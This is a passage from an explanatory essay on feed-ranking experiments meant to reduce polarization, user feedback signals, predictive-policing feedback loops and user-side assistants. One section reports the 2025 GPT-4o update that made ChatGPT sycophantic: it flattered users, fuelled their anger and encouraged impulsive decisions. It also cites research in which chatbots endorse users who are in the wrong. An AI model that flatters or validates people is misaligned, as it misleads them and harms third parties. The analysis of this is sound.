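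The experiment lasted ten days. After three days of ordinary use, the extension moved hostile posts down the feed for one group and added them to the feed for another, while control groups kept their usual feeds. Participants rated their feelings towards the other party from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). Seeing fewer hostile posts raised the rating by 2.1 points (95% confidence interval 0.15 to 4.06), and seeing more lowered it by 2.5 points (0.17 to 4.79).

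Both intervals only just exclude zero, but the two results support each other because feelings moved in opposite directions. Three-quarters of participants noticed no change to their experience on X, so few can have tailored their answers to what they thought the researchers wanted. Participants who saw fewer hostile posts were also less angry and sad while scrolling, but this effect had faded by the final survey. Nobody checked whether the warmer feelings lasted longer than a day.

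In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) ran a longer and larger test. They held a competition for new ranking algorithms, then tested three of the entries and two of their own. The 9,386 participants used Facebook, Reddit or X on a desktop computer, where a browser extension reordered, replaced or added to roughly the first 50 posts the platform had picked. The platforms' engagement-based rankings therefore still determined most of the posts that could appear. The experiment ran for six months around the 2024 US presidential election, from September to February. Some of the algorithms started late, and participants had used their new feeds for three or four months when they answered the last survey.

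The researchers combined two questions into an index of polarization: how warmly people felt towards each party, and how comfortable they were having friends in each. Across all five rankers, the index fell by 0.027 standard deviations (standard error 0.012, 95% interval about 0.003 to 0.051). An effect of this size would move a person from the 50th percentile of the population to the 51st.

The paper also reports that the gap between people's warmth towards their own party and the other party shrank by 1.5 degrees, from an average of about 40. Taken alone, this change is not statistically significant at the usual 5% level. Stray and colleagues compare it to two and a half years of the long-term rise in American polarization, which makes it sound larger than it is.

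| Ranker | What it did | Change in polarization, with 95% margin | Facebook, minutes a day | X | Reddit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | Moved up posts with qualities such as compassion and reasoning | −0.015 ± 0.037 | −0.30 | +0.15 | −0.19 |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | Did the same, and moved down insults, threats and outrage | −0.042 ± 0.033 | −0.37 | +0.48 | −0.22 |
| Challenging Stereotypes | Swapped political posts for ones that defy party stereotypes | −0.020 ± 0.037 | −0.46 | +0.36 | −0.14 |
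| Diverse Approval | Swapped political posts for ones likely to interest both parties | −0.011 ± 0.035 | +0.06 | −0.51 | +0.01 |
| Add News | Inserted posts from 95 reliable outlets of varied politics | −0.044 ± 0.033 | −0.38 | +0.19 | −0.04 |

All five estimates are in the direction of less polarization, but only two are statistically distinguishable from zero, and the experiment was too small to show which ranker works best. Diverse Approval, the ranker closest to the bridging term in the formula above, has the smallest estimate. It used a language model to predict what each party would approve of, and the researchers didn't systematically check the predictions, so this approach may work better than it did in the experiment. For now, the evidence is stronger for penalising hostility and adding news than for rewarding approval from both parties.

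A third team, led by William Brady, used Bluesky, which lets outsiders build their own feeds. The team randomly gave 2,000 Democrats and Republicans one of three feeds for eight weeks around the 2024 election, according to Northwestern University's *'Diversifying' social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment* (2026). One feed ranked posts by predicted engagement, another ranked them by time, and the third, called "diversified extremity", was meant to reduce the influence of extreme users. The peer review file of *Redesigning algorithms to intervene on social norm misperceptions during a national election* (Brady, Doyle and colleagues, 2026) describes the plan for this third feed. It would start from the engagement ranking, then move constructive political posts up and move down political posts that were toxic or came from people who post more than five times a day.

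The engagement feed showed people about 37% more moral outrage than the time-ordered feed before the election, and nearly 80% more after it. It also made them think that the people in their network were more hostile to the other party. The diversified feed contained less toxicity and outrage than the engagement feed. But according to an online summary of the article, it reduced group-based, moralised and emotional posts by only 6–7%, and had no significant effect on how hostile people thought the parties were. A referee had warned that groups of about 530, the size first planned, were too small to detect changes in partisan feeling, and the final groups were only slightly larger. The lack of a significant effect is therefore weak evidence about whether the diversified feed changed these perceptions.

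### Effects on what people believe

Feeds can also affect whether people's beliefs are true. Jason Burton of the University of Copenhagen and colleagues tested this in an experiment published in 2026 as *Simple changes to content curation algorithms affect the beliefs people form*. According to an earlier version of the paper (Burton, Herzog and Lorenz-Spreen, 2024), 500 Americans voted on 72 short posts about six topics. Some topics were matters of opinion, such as whether public bathrooms should be gender neutral. Others had answers that nobody yet knew, such as whether July 2023 would be the hottest July on record. People had a 57% chance of upvoting a post that matched their view and a 24% chance of upvoting one that didn't.

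Another 1,000 people then stated their beliefs, read three posts on each topic and stated their beliefs again. A personalised engagement feed showed the posts that their own political side had upvoted most. A bridging feed showed the posts whose upvotes were split most evenly between liberals and conservatives. An "intelligence-based" feed showed liberals the posts that conservatives had upvoted and liberals had passed over, and did the reverse for conservatives, so that people saw arguments their own side neglected.

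In the University of Copenhagen's *Alternative SoMe algorithms can help users form more accurate and less polarized beliefs*, the personalised engagement feed left people with more polarized and less accurate beliefs than any other feed, yet people rated it as more insightful. The intelligence-based feed improved accuracy, while the bridging feed increased agreement only in some cases. This may be partly because the bridging feed's rule counts a post liked by three liberals and three conservatives as more balanced than one liked by 80 liberals and 60 conservatives. Burton and colleagues also point out that agreement isn't always desirable, since a society is better off divided over how far the sea will rise than united behind a wrong answer.

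The experiment shows that ranking can change beliefs, but not how much it does so in ordinary life, because participants read three posts in a survey rather than scrolling for years. The Bluesky experiment adds evidence from real use. People with the engagement feed underestimated how tolerant others in their network were of toxic posts, which the researchers had not expected. Brady suggests in Kellogg Insight's *Can We Take the Doom Out of Scrolling?* (2026) that people saw the quarrels under toxic posts and took them as a sign of disapproval.

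### What happened to engagement

In the Prosocial Ranking Challenge, average time on Facebook fell by 0.37 minutes a day, or about 7%, and time on Reddit fell by 0.2 minutes, or about 11%. Time on X rose by 0.32 minutes, also about 11%. Across the three platforms, people spent about 2% less time, a change that could be due to chance.

The researchers don't know why X was different. Stafford, in *Another algorithm is possible*, guesses that X had made its feed so infuriating that people welcomed a break from it. Another possible explanation is that the extension worked only on desktop computers. If people found the new feed more pleasant than the one on their phones, they may have moved some of their scrolling to their computers without scrolling more overall.

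Accounts of Piccardi's experiment differ. The earlier version reports no significant change in visits, time or likes, whereas The Decoder reports that people with the cleaner feeds spent less time on X and liked fewer posts. The earlier figures were in the same direction, with people liking 4.15% of posts in the cleaner feed and 4.96% in the ordinary one, but chance could explain that difference in an experiment of this size.

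Users' opinions of the redesigned feeds were also mixed. After the election, Brady's participants enjoyed Bluesky more with the diversified feed than with the engagement feed. Participants in the Prosocial Ranking Challenge reported slightly worse experiences than the control group, by 0.038 standard deviations, mostly because of Add News and Challenging Stereotypes. Both rankers inserted posts from accounts people hadn't chosen to follow, and news is often unpleasant. One of the two rankers that clearly reduced polarization therefore also made people's time online slightly worse.

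### Why Meta's experiments found no effect

During the 2020 US election, researchers working with Meta tested other changes to Facebook and Instagram feeds. They removed reshared posts for some people, showed others less content from politically like-minded sources, and gave others a chronological feed. None of these changes had a detectable effect on polarization or other political attitudes. Stray and colleagues also mention a 2026 study that switched X users between the platform's ranking and chronological order and found no change in how users felt about the other party.

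Prosocial Ranking Challenge's *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement* gives the most likely reason, which is that the Meta experiments tested different algorithms. Those algorithms changed who a post came from or when it appeared, but didn't select posts by tone. A feed with fewer posts from like-minded friends may have more from opponents, including the rudest ones. This can't be the whole explanation, though, because Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023), in *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, report that showing people less content from like-minded sources also reduced the uncivil posts they saw, and their attitudes still didn't change.

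The platform may also matter. Only a small share of what people see on Facebook is about politics or news. In Piccardi's experiment, politics and social issues made up 32% of the feed, partly because the researchers excluded anyone whose feed had less than 5% of this content. When Stray and colleagues left out everyone who had used X before their experiment, the estimated effect on polarization fell from 0.027 to 0.015 and was no longer distinguishable from zero. This is weak evidence that the platform matters, because leaving out only people who had used X for more than five minutes a week made no difference.

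The results may also conflict less than they seem to. An experiment with a margin of error of 0.06 standard deviations would fail to detect a true effect of 0.027 more than four times in five. Changing a feed probably alters partisan feeling, but so slightly that researchers can detect the effect only with a well-targeted change and thousands of participants.

### Less hostility is not the same as more freedom

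These field experiments measured relations between Democrats and Republicans, and party supporters are not an oppressed group in Iris Marion Young's sense. Hostility between groups can also fall without reducing oppression. For example, a tenant and a landlord can come to dislike each other less while the landlord keeps evicting people. None of the experiments measured whether a disadvantaged group was listened to more, became safer or gained power.

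Amber Young's definition of oppression, unjust control over what people think or do, fits the complaint about feeds better. The evidence suggests that ranking strongly affects what people see, has some effect on what they believe about others, and has little effect on how they feel or behave within a few months. On Bluesky, the engagement feed showed people far more outrage without detectably changing what they posted, liked or shared, which looks more like influence than control. A bridging feed also steers people's attention towards someone else's goal. The participants had agreed to let researchers do this, but a platform could do it to everyone without asking.

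A more serious worry is that a feed designed to reduce anger will quiet people who have good reason to be angry. Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic uses classifiers from Jigsaw, a Google unit, to score each post:

score = average of six constructive qualities − ½ × manipulation − ½ × toxicity

The constructive qualities include reasoning and telling a personal story. Manipulation covers fearmongering, stereotyping and a group of three related traits that includes moral outrage. The classifier's definition of moral outrage is anger, disgust or frustration at those "who seem to violate the author's ethical values or standards", a description that fits most protests against injustice.

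Suppose the evicted tenant writes a post that scores 0.9 for personal story, 0.6 for reasoning, 0.9 for moral outrage and 0.6 for alienation, which includes talk of "us" and "them". Each constructive quality has a weight of 1/6, and outrage and alienation each have a weight of 1/18. The post gains 0.25 for story and reasoning and loses 0.08 for outrage and alienation, so it scores 0.17. Suppose a neighbour writes only "Shame on these parasites!", with the same outrage and alienation, no story or reasoning, and 0.4 for insult, which has a weight of 1/8. The neighbour's post scores −0.13. An angry post can therefore score fairly well if the writer explains the anger, but the formula penalises slogans and chants, which are how crowds usually protest.

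Other designs are riskier for protesters. Diverse Approval replaced every post about political or social issues with posts that a model predicted both parties would value. A complaint that the majority is mistreating a minority often fails that test when it matters most. In 1961, Gallup found that far more Americans disapproved than approved of the Freedom Riders, who were challenging segregation on buses. Brady's rule against frequent posters could bury posts by someone reporting live from a demonstration. Classifiers can also be less accurate for some groups than others, as the toxicity detector described earlier was on posts by African American authors.

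Changing feeds to reduce polarization may also weaken solidarity. In the Prosocial Ranking Challenge, roughly half of the fall in polarization came from people feeling cooler towards their own side, although neither half was statistically significant on its own. Less blind loyalty may be good for a democracy, but movements of people with little money or influence depend on their members' loyalty to one another.

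Stray and colleagues, who design such feeds, reply that they want to make conflict constructive, not eliminate it. Brady and colleagues told their reviewers that strong moral opinions stayed in the feed during pilot tests unless they came with something toxic, such as a personal attack. Brady also argues that many people keep their opinions to themselves because they fear being attacked. Racial and religious minorities are common targets, so a feed that demotes abuse may protect their speech. Engagement ranking does not reliably help protest, since it promotes a mocking reply to the tenant as readily as the tenant's complaint.

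This reply is convincing for threats and attacks on someone's identity, but less so for outrage. In the full experiment, Brady's diversified feed reduced moral outrage as well as toxicity. It also contained less constructive content than the engagement feed, although the team had designed it to promote such content. There is also no evidence yet that quiet people speak up in a calmer feed, since the amount participants posted didn't change significantly.

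A designer could keep the penalties for threats and identity attacks and drop the one for moral outrage. Nobody knows how much that would reduce the ranker's effect. Uprank Bridging, which has no penalties, had a smaller estimated effect than the version with penalties, but the difference could be chance. The researchers could find out how much protest their rankers moved down the feed. They recorded 196 million posts and comments that participants saw, but hadn't begun to analyse the text when they announced their results.

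### Whether platforms have a reason to change

If the extra time on X is real and also appears on phones, X could earn more from a less hostile feed. Facebook and Reddit would probably earn less. A platform that earns $10 billion a year from advertising, in proportion to the time people spend on it, would lose about $700 million a year if that time fell by 7%. Stray and colleagues could not refine their rankers with users first, as a company would, so a platform might be able to reduce the loss. Their results still count against the assumption that every platform has already found its most profitable feed and would therefore lose money from any change made for social benefit.

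Brady thinks platforms also have a long-term reason to change, because people have started to use social media less and a narrow focus on short-term engagement works less well than it did. That would matter more to a company than a few seconds a day. But no experiment has lasted long enough to show that people with a calmer feed stay for years, and the slightly worse experiences in the Prosocial Ranking Challenge are a reason to doubt that they would.

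Platforms have adopted bridging in some smaller features. X's Community Notes adds a correction to a post when people who usually disagree both find the correction helpful, and Meta has used a similar signal to rank comments. Adopting bridging in the main feed is harder because that feed earns the advertising money, while the benefits of calmer politics go to everyone, including people who never use the platform. Burton and colleagues therefore suggest that regulation may be necessary. But a law requiring platforms to demote angry political posts would be dangerous, because the government deciding what counts as too angry is often the one people are protesting against.

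A platform-wide change might do more good than the experiments suggest. It would reach phones, people who became less hostile would share fewer hostile posts, and politicians and journalists might change their style to suit the new ranking. But they might also learn to imitate whatever the classifiers reward, for example by inventing touching personal stories. Stray and colleagues could not test any of this because they changed the feeds of only a few thousand people among millions.

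Some of the team are now building GreenEarth, open-source software that would let people on Bluesky and related apps choose feeds of this kind. They don't need a large company's consent, but the software will reach only people who look for a different feed, and those with the most hostile feeds may be happy with them.

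## Changing what counts as user feedback

A platform can't easily tell whether people with hostile feeds are happy with them, because it judges happiness mainly by clicks and time spent. A designer can change what counts as evidence that a system did well without changing the system's purpose. User feedback comes in roughly four kinds.

| Kind | Example | Effort | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
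| Behavioural trace | Someone pauses on a post | None | Whether they were glad they paused |
| Rating | Someone gives an answer a thumbs-up | A second | The reason, and any effect that appears later |
| Stated wish | Someone asks for less crime news | Minutes, and some thought | What they read when tired or bored |
| Formal challenge | A refused borrower disputes the decision | Hours, and often documents | People without the time or confidence to complain |

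Schnabel, Ramos and Amershi (2020) call traces "implicit" feedback in *Who doesn't like dinosaurs?* and point out that people have little control over which traces a system uses. Ratings and stated wishes are "explicit" feedback, which people know they are giving. A formal challenge is also explicit, but it is a request for somebody to reconsider one decision.

### What people click and what they say they want

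Revealed preferences are wants that researchers infer from people's behaviour, and stated preferences are wants that people express when asked. The case against relying on behaviour is that people often react before they think. Someone may stop at an angry headline out of habit and regret it later, but the platform records only the stop. One participant in a study of young Americans' news habits liked a single conspiracy post and then got many more that they didn't want.

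In *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation*, Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia (2026) gave people one minute to scroll through eight real Facebook posts and react as they normally would. The participants then divided 10 coins among eight similar posts, according to how much of each kind they wanted in an ideal feed. They gave significantly more coins to posts from reliable sources but hadn't reacted to such posts any more often.

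The study is weak evidence of how common this gap is. Kim and colleagues dropped the four people who showed no gap, because they wanted to interview people who had one. The test for the other 34 was lenient. They qualified if they reacted to low-quality news and then gave that kind of post one coin or none, but they had only 10 coins for eight posts, an average of 1.25 per post.

Twenty of them then arranged 15 posts for an imaginary user, such as a young activist or a young conservative. Their feeds put reliable sources near the top and were even less like a ranking by total engagement than random orderings were. They also kept a mix of political views. In the earlier comparison of Twitter's ranking with time order, by contrast, ranking tweets by what users said they wanted reduced anger and hostility but may also have reinforced echo chambers. Designing for an imaginary person made participants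 less likely to flatter themselves. But it also meant they were choosing for someone else, and many people would recommend a newspaper to a stranger that they wouldn't read themselves.

The usual objection to using people's stated wishes as feedback is that they describe an ideal self. *Agency Aspirations* (2024) describes a mock news service that tracked the reading of 16 people in Britain, sorted them into "news personality types" and let them change their type. Most liked having the choice, but only seven used it. Some of the others thought their type was right. One participant expected to stop caring after a few days, and another didn't want to give the system any more information. Several saw the setting as a way to become better readers.

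The service later overrode every participant's type, including types it had assigned itself, because the participant's behaviour no longer fitted the type. The researchers concede that the override may have been too strict. Even so, many participants accepted the new type, and one said "I think now this is like my real self". People's agreement with a system's description of them is therefore weak evidence that the description is accurate.

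Asking people also takes time, though good questions take less. Schnabel and colleagues recruited 518 people, gave each person one of four short surveys, and then had them bookmark articles and pictures from a set of 24. They measured accuracy with a score from 0 to 1 that accounts for both wrong predictions and missed bookmarks.

| Survey | Typical time | Accuracy in predicting bookmarks |
|---|---|---|
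| Choose favourite categories | 16 seconds | 0.30 |
| Personality quiz | 29 seconds | 0.26 |
| Qualities, activities, inspirations and current goals | 38 seconds | 0.34 |
| Rate 12 items | 55 seconds | 0.30 |

Leaving out the question about goals, such as learning a language, lowered the third survey's accuracy to 0.28. Aspirations can therefore help predict choices. But participants were saving things for later, and that is when people are most likely to choose the article they think they ought to read.

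Neither what people say they want nor what they click on should automatically take priority. A person's clicks may reflect a love of football gossip that they were too embarrassed to mention, or a gambling habit they are trying to break. A fairer test, which none of these studies ran, would give people the feed they asked for and see whether they kept it after a few months.

### When a system creates its own evidence

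Traces would have another weakness even if everyone clicked only on what they valued. People can react only to what a system shows them, so its past outputs shape the data used for its next ones. This effect is easy to calculate in predictive policing, where software predicts where crime will happen, police patrol there, and the incidents they find go into the records used for the next prediction.

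Ensign and colleagues model this process mathematically in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (2017). Suppose two districts have equal crime, but past records contain 60 incidents from the first and 40 from the second. Each day the police send one patrol to one district, and it finds one incident wherever it goes.

If the chance of a patrol follows the records, the first district gets the patrol with probability 0.6. The expected share of records from the first district after one day is:

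0.6 × 61/101 + 0.4 × 60/101 = 60.6/101 = 0.6

The same calculation applies every day, so the expected share stays at 60%. In any one city, the share settles at a level that depends on luck, usually between 50% and 70%. The police might take this stability as a sign that the first district really has more crime.

If patrols always go to the district with more records, nobody finds anything in the other district. After 100 days, the first has 160 records and the other has 40, and the larger share keeps rising towards 100%.

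One correction is to divide each incident by the chance that a patrol was there to find it. On the first day, an incident in the first district counts as 1/0.6, or 1.67, and one in the second counts as 1/0.4, or 2.5. Each district then gains one weighted incident a day on average (0.6 × 1.67 and 0.4 × 2.5), so the original difference of 20 shrinks relative to the totals.

| Share of records from the first district | Patrols follow the records | Patrols always go to the higher district | Patrols follow weighted records |
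|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| After 100 days | 60% | 80% | about 53% |
| After 1,000 days | 60% | 96% | about 50% |

Ensign and colleagues propose a similar correction, which discards some incidents from heavily patrolled districts. They also show that without a correction, a small real difference between districts can lead to a large difference in patrols. If a patrol has an 11% chance of finding an incident in one district and 10% in the other, the first eventually gets nearly all the patrols, even when police divide patrols in proportion to each district's records. This can take a long time. If the districts start with 50 records each, the first will have only about 61% of the records by the time the second has 5,000. A system that relies mainly on recent records would concentrate patrols faster.

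The correction needs every district to have some chance of a patrol, so it can't fix the rule of always going to the higher one. It also assumes that officers behave the same way everywhere. If they record half the incidents they see in the first district and a quarter in the second, the weighted records will settle at 67% to 33% even though crime is equal. A column from the American Mathematical Society argues that reweighting can't solve the basic problem of predicting from crime reports, and this example supports that argument. Residents of the first district also have no way to report through the software that the patrols are harming them, because its user is the police force.

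*Oxford Handbook on AI Ethics Book Chapter on Race and Gender* (2019) makes the same criticism of hiring tools trained on data about past employees. The criticism is weaker if the company sometimes hires people the tool rated poorly and records how they perform.

### Buttons that say no

Feeds can collect better evidence by letting people object to what they see. How well the buttons for this appear to work depends on how they are tested. In 2022 Mozilla, the non-profit group behind the Firefox browser, published an audit of YouTube using data from more than 20,000 volunteers. Compared with a control group whose button did nothing, pressing "not interested" prevented only 11% of unwanted recommendations, while "don't recommend channel" prevented 43%.

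Researchers at the University of Michigan got a very different result from simulated accounts. Each account watched many videos on one topic, then repeatedly pressed a single button to remove them. "Not interested" removed an average of 88% of the topic's videos from the home page, but had little effect on the recommendations beside a video. The two results are compatible, because the button seems to work when someone presses it repeatedly about one obvious topic, while Mozilla's volunteers objected to many different things during ordinary use. In the Michigan team's survey of 300 American users, 44% didn't know the button existed.

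Newer controls let people say in advance what they want to see more or less of. In 2025 TikTok introduced sliders that change how often broad topics appear but don't remove a topic entirely. In December 2025 Instagram began showing American users a list of the interests it had inferred for its video feed and letting them edit it. In early 2026 Threads, another Meta app, added a feature that adjusts a user's feed for three days after they post a public request beginning "Dear Algo". A person who wants to use it to see less about miscarriage has to say so publicly.

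No one seems to have independently tested how well these newer controls work. The controls also mostly let users change which subjects they see, rather than what the feed is designed to do. A user can ask for less sport, but can't ask for a feed that doesn't predict what will keep them watching.

### Ranking by values

Jahanbakhsh, Robertson and colleagues (2026), in *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms*, offered people a more fundamental choice. They used 19 values from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory, including caring, tradition, wealth and equality. A language model scored how strongly each post expressed each value, from 0 to 6, and users set a weight for each value between −1 and 1. The ranking has the same form as X's formula, with values in place of actions:

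score = Σ ( user's weightₖ × strength of value k in the post )

Suppose someone weights caring at 1, equality at 0.5 and wealth at −1. A post about neighbours raising money for an evicted family, rated 5 for caring and 2 for equality, scores 6. A post boasting about a property portfolio, rated 6 for wealth, scores −6.

To test whether people could recognise the result, the researchers first showed 141 X users two unlabelled versions of their own feed, one in X's order and one ranked by a value the person held strongly. Participants correctly identified the feed ranked by their value 76.1% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Caring was easy to recognise, but participants did no better than chance with "respect", meaning avoiding upsetting others. In a second experiment, 250 people moved the sliders themselves. They recognised their feed 72.6% of the time if they had moved one slider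 and 61.5% if they had moved more than one.

The 47 people who could use all 19 sliders created orders that were almost unrelated to X's. The average rank correlation was 0.06, on a scale where 1 means the same order, 0 means no relation and −1 means the reverse. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues conclude that current ranking doesn't reflect the values users want to see.

That conclusion goes further than the evidence. The value formula doesn't account for whether a post is interesting, relevant or from a friend, so even random slider settings might produce a correlation near zero. X had also selected all the posts before the experiment began. Nobody tested whether people liked their new feeds better or would still use them a month later. However, the settings did seem to reflect people's values, since 93.6% of participants set the sliders in a pattern that at least loosely matched their answers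 to a separate values questionnaire.

Sliders are less likely to silence protest than a platform-wide penalty for outrage, because someone who cares about evictions can turn up the equality slider. But sliders change only what the person who sets them reads. If the landlord's other tenants turn equality down, the evicted tenant's post won't reach them, whatever the evicted tenant's own settings are.

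### Thumbs-up for flattery

Asking people for an opinion can also go wrong, as it has with chatbots. On April 25, 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, in a way that made it sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. The model also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later.

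OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company combines several signals of a good answer during training, including whether it is correct, safe and helpful. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Suppose, for example, that the main signal scores a candid answer 0.7 and a flattering one 0.5, and that users' predicted approval is 0.6 and 0.9 respectively. If training adds w times the approval to the main signal, the candid answer has the higher total as long as w is below about 0.67. Above that, training makes flattery more likely, even though the main signal alone still scores the candid answer higher.

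Some expert testers warned OpenAI that the model "felt" slightly off, but its standard test results looked good and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. None of the tests OpenAI required before a launch measured sycophancy, so it sided with the users. That was a reasonable mistake to make once, since a company that always overruled its users in favour of its own experts could be criticised for that instead. In the earlier *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much attention to short-term feedback and promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction.

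Later research suggests that the problem goes well beyond one update. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) compared 11 models with human advisers and found that the models endorsed users' actions 49% more often. They also tested the models on 2,000 posts from an online forum, chosen because readers had judged the writer to be in the wrong, and the models sided with the writer in 51% of cases. Developers have since replaced many of these models.

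Cheng and colleagues then had 800 people discuss a real quarrel with either a sycophantic chatbot or a more critical one. People who got the sycophantic version felt about 25% more in the right and were about 10% less willing to apologise or make amends. They also trusted it more and were keener to use it again. The study measured intentions after one conversation, and some people may have apologised anyway. Still, it shows why a user's rating can't detect this harm, since the person the advice might hurt most is the other party to the quarrel, who doesn't rate the chatbot.

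OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy before launches and to let concerns about behaviour stop a release even when users like the model. For GPT-5, released in August 2025, it scored answers for sycophancy and used the scores in training. In an early measurement on real conversations, sycophantic answers were less common than with the latest GPT-4o, by 69% among free users and 75% among paying users. These figures come from OpenAI's own scoring, so they depend on where it draws the line between flattery and kindness, and many users drew that line differently. When GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o, so many people protested, some because they missed the old model's warmth, that OpenAI restored it for paying subscribers within days.

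### How an average hides a minority

Developers also collect ratings from paid raters, and usually fit a single reward model to all the ratings. Suppose a user asks what to do about a security guard who keeps following them around a shop. Answer A suggests that the guard is just doing a job. Answer B says this may be racial profiling and explains how to complain. Among 80 raters from the majority, 70% prefer A. Among 20 raters from a minority that guards often follow, 90% prefer B.

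Overall, 58 of the 100 raters prefer A, so the reward model learns to score A higher by ln(58/42), or 0.32. Training then widens this modest lead. In the standard method, with a penalty of weight β for drifting from the original model, the best the chatbot can do is:

odds of A after training = odds before × e^(score gap / β)

If the original model was equally likely to give either answer and β is 0.1, the odds of A become about 25 to 1. The model now gives A 96% of the time, although only 58% of raters prefer it. Its answers barely reflect the minority's strong objection, and a developer who looks only at the average sees a model that does what most people want.

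Several methods preserve the disagreement among raters. "Jury learning", which Mitchell Gordon and colleagues proposed in 2022 for judging whether online comments are toxic, predicts how each rater would judge a case and lets the designer choose whose judgements count. A jury with equal numbers from both groups would prefer B, since only 40% of its members would choose A. When Gordon's team asked content moderators to choose juries, the moderators picked diverse ones, which changed 14% of the decisions. Another method maximises the approval of whichever group is least satisfied. It also selects B, because 30% of the majority prefer B, while only 10% of the minority prefer A.

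With these methods, someone must openly choose how to weigh different groups' preferences, a choice that averaging hides. A designer who protects the least satisfied group will protect it even if it dislikes accurate answers about vaccines. Members of a group also disagree with each other, as the 10% of minority raters who preferred A show. The chatbot could instead learn each user's own preferences. Minority users would then no longer get answers chosen to suit the majority, but flattery would return, because the chatbot would learn to tell users they are right if they enjoy hearing it.

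The question about the guard might have a better answer than A or B, one that gives both explanations and a way to tell them apart. Raters who can only choose between A and B can't ask for it. Letting them write a sentence about their choice would help, though reading those sentences takes more work than counting votes.

### More power, or more data

However good these signals are, they all go to the company that owns the system, which decides how much weight to give them and can change that weight without telling anyone. OpenAI wrote that interpreting feedback correctly was "ultimately our responsibility", which is an honest statement and also an acknowledgment that OpenAI has the power to decide how feedback is used.

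Richer feedback can leave users worse off, so the participant in *Agency Aspirations* who didn't want to give the system more information had a sensible worry. A person who sets tradition to 1 and tolerance to −1 tells the platform something about their religion or politics that it might otherwise have had to guess, and advertisers would pay for that information. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues acknowledge that a platform or government could also use their method to impose values on people.

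A platform could keep slider settings on the user's own device, bar their use in advertising and show people how much their last change altered the feed. Users could then say what they want at less risk, and the platform would find it harder to ignore them. This would be better than going back to behavioural traces, which reveal a great deal about people without asking them. But users still could not change the platform's purpose, and a million people adjusting their settings separately would put little pressure on a company unless they could act together, perhaps through an assistant that bargains for many of them.

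### Appeals as evidence

A formal challenge can give people more power because someone may have a duty to answer it. European data protection law gives people a right to contest some fully automated decisions, and the EU's Digital Services Act lets users dispute a platform's decision to remove or demote a post for breaking its rules. The platform can't use software alone to decide these complaints. An appeal can still do little to help people, as under Australia's Robodebt scheme, where they had to prove they owed nothing.

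Appeals also supply evidence that a system otherwise never gets. Of the 150 people the lender refused, 90 would have repaid. If some of them appeal and win, the lender's records will include their repayments.

But the people who appeal are not typical. Suppose the 90 include 45 from each of two groups, and that 40% of those in group A appeal but only 20% of those in group B do, because they have less reason to expect a fair hearing. If all the appeals succeed, the lender corrects 18 mistakes about group A and nine about group B. A model trained on these corrections will become less harsh mainly towards group A, even though it was equally harsh on both groups.

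Weighting each successful appeal by one over the chance of appealing would correct the imbalance, as it did for the patrols. But the lender doesn't know that chance, because it doesn't know how many wrongly refused people stayed silent, whereas the police know where they sent their patrols. The lender could estimate it by lending to a random tenth of the people it refuses, including some who would never have complained. Of those 15, on average nine would repay and six would default, so the lender would lose 6 × $400 − 9 × $100, or $1,500, out of a profit of $65,000. The six who defaulted would be left with debts they couldn't repay, so the lender ought to make these loans smaller or forgive them more readily.

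An appeal works best against a mistake in applying a rule. An applicant from the neighbourhood where 25% of people default can ask the lender to remove someone else's missed payment from their file. If the file is accurate, even an applicant who would have repaid can dispute only the lender's 20% limit, and appeals procedures rarely allow that.

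## Assistants that act for the user against the platform

A borrower who can't dispute the lender's 20% limit might still do better with their own software, which could choose what to show the lender, collect rival offers and find other borrowers who want the limit changed. Kane and colleagues propose such software, which they call an emancipatory assistant, as their answer to the oppression they see in machine learning. No company seems to sell one built to their design, but the personal agents that OpenAI and Meta launched in 2026 can do some of the same things. Amazon has gone to court to keep another company's agent out of its store.

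### A second system for one user

The assistant is also a machine learning system. The lender's model minimises its average error over all borrowers, whereas Kane and colleagues would optimise the assistant for its individual user's "emancipatory outcomes" and have it oppose the platform's systems when necessary.

For example, a job site may be choosing between two vacancies to put at the top of a user's page. One earns the site $5, and the user would rate it 2 out of 10. The other earns $3, and the user would rate it 6. The site's system shows the first, but the assistant would look for the second. When the same vacancy is best for both the site and the user, the assistant doesn't need to act against the site.

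Unlike the site's revenue, the amount a job vacancy adds to a person's freedom isn't recorded anywhere, so the assistant's designers still have to find a training label for it. Kane and colleagues propose that the assistant work out with each user what that person wants, using a method they borrow from a teacher of adult literacy.

### What the design borrows from Paulo Freire

Paulo Freire worked in northeastern Brazil, where about 15 million of the 25 million inhabitants could not read in 1962. Illiterate people couldn't vote in presidential elections. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paulo Freire* describes the "cultural circles" that Freire ran in place of classes. Their leaders, called coordinators instead of teachers, helped participants learn to read by discussing their own work and living conditions. Freire wanted them to develop critical consciousness, an awareness of their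 position in society and their power to change it. The opposite was "banking" education, in which a teacher deposits facts and students store them.

Grant says that Kane and colleagues borrow the idea that oppressed and oppressor should educate each other, without one overthrowing the other. The user would learn what the platform is maximising and what they themselves want, and the platform would learn to take those wishes into account. Amber Young doubts that a platform will or can change by listening, as a teacher can. In the Sam M. Walton College of Business interview, Young says the process then needs "a representative from the oppressor group to stand in". The assistant takes that role, because it is the same kind of technology as the platform's systems and can deal with them, but it works for the user.

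This is a selective reading of Freire. He writes in *Pedagogy of the Oppressed* that the oppressed must free their oppressors as well as themselves, which supports the idea of mutual education. But he also insists that this pedagogy "cannot be developed or practiced by the oppressor", so a stand-in for the oppressor is an odd choice of teacher.

### Four design principles

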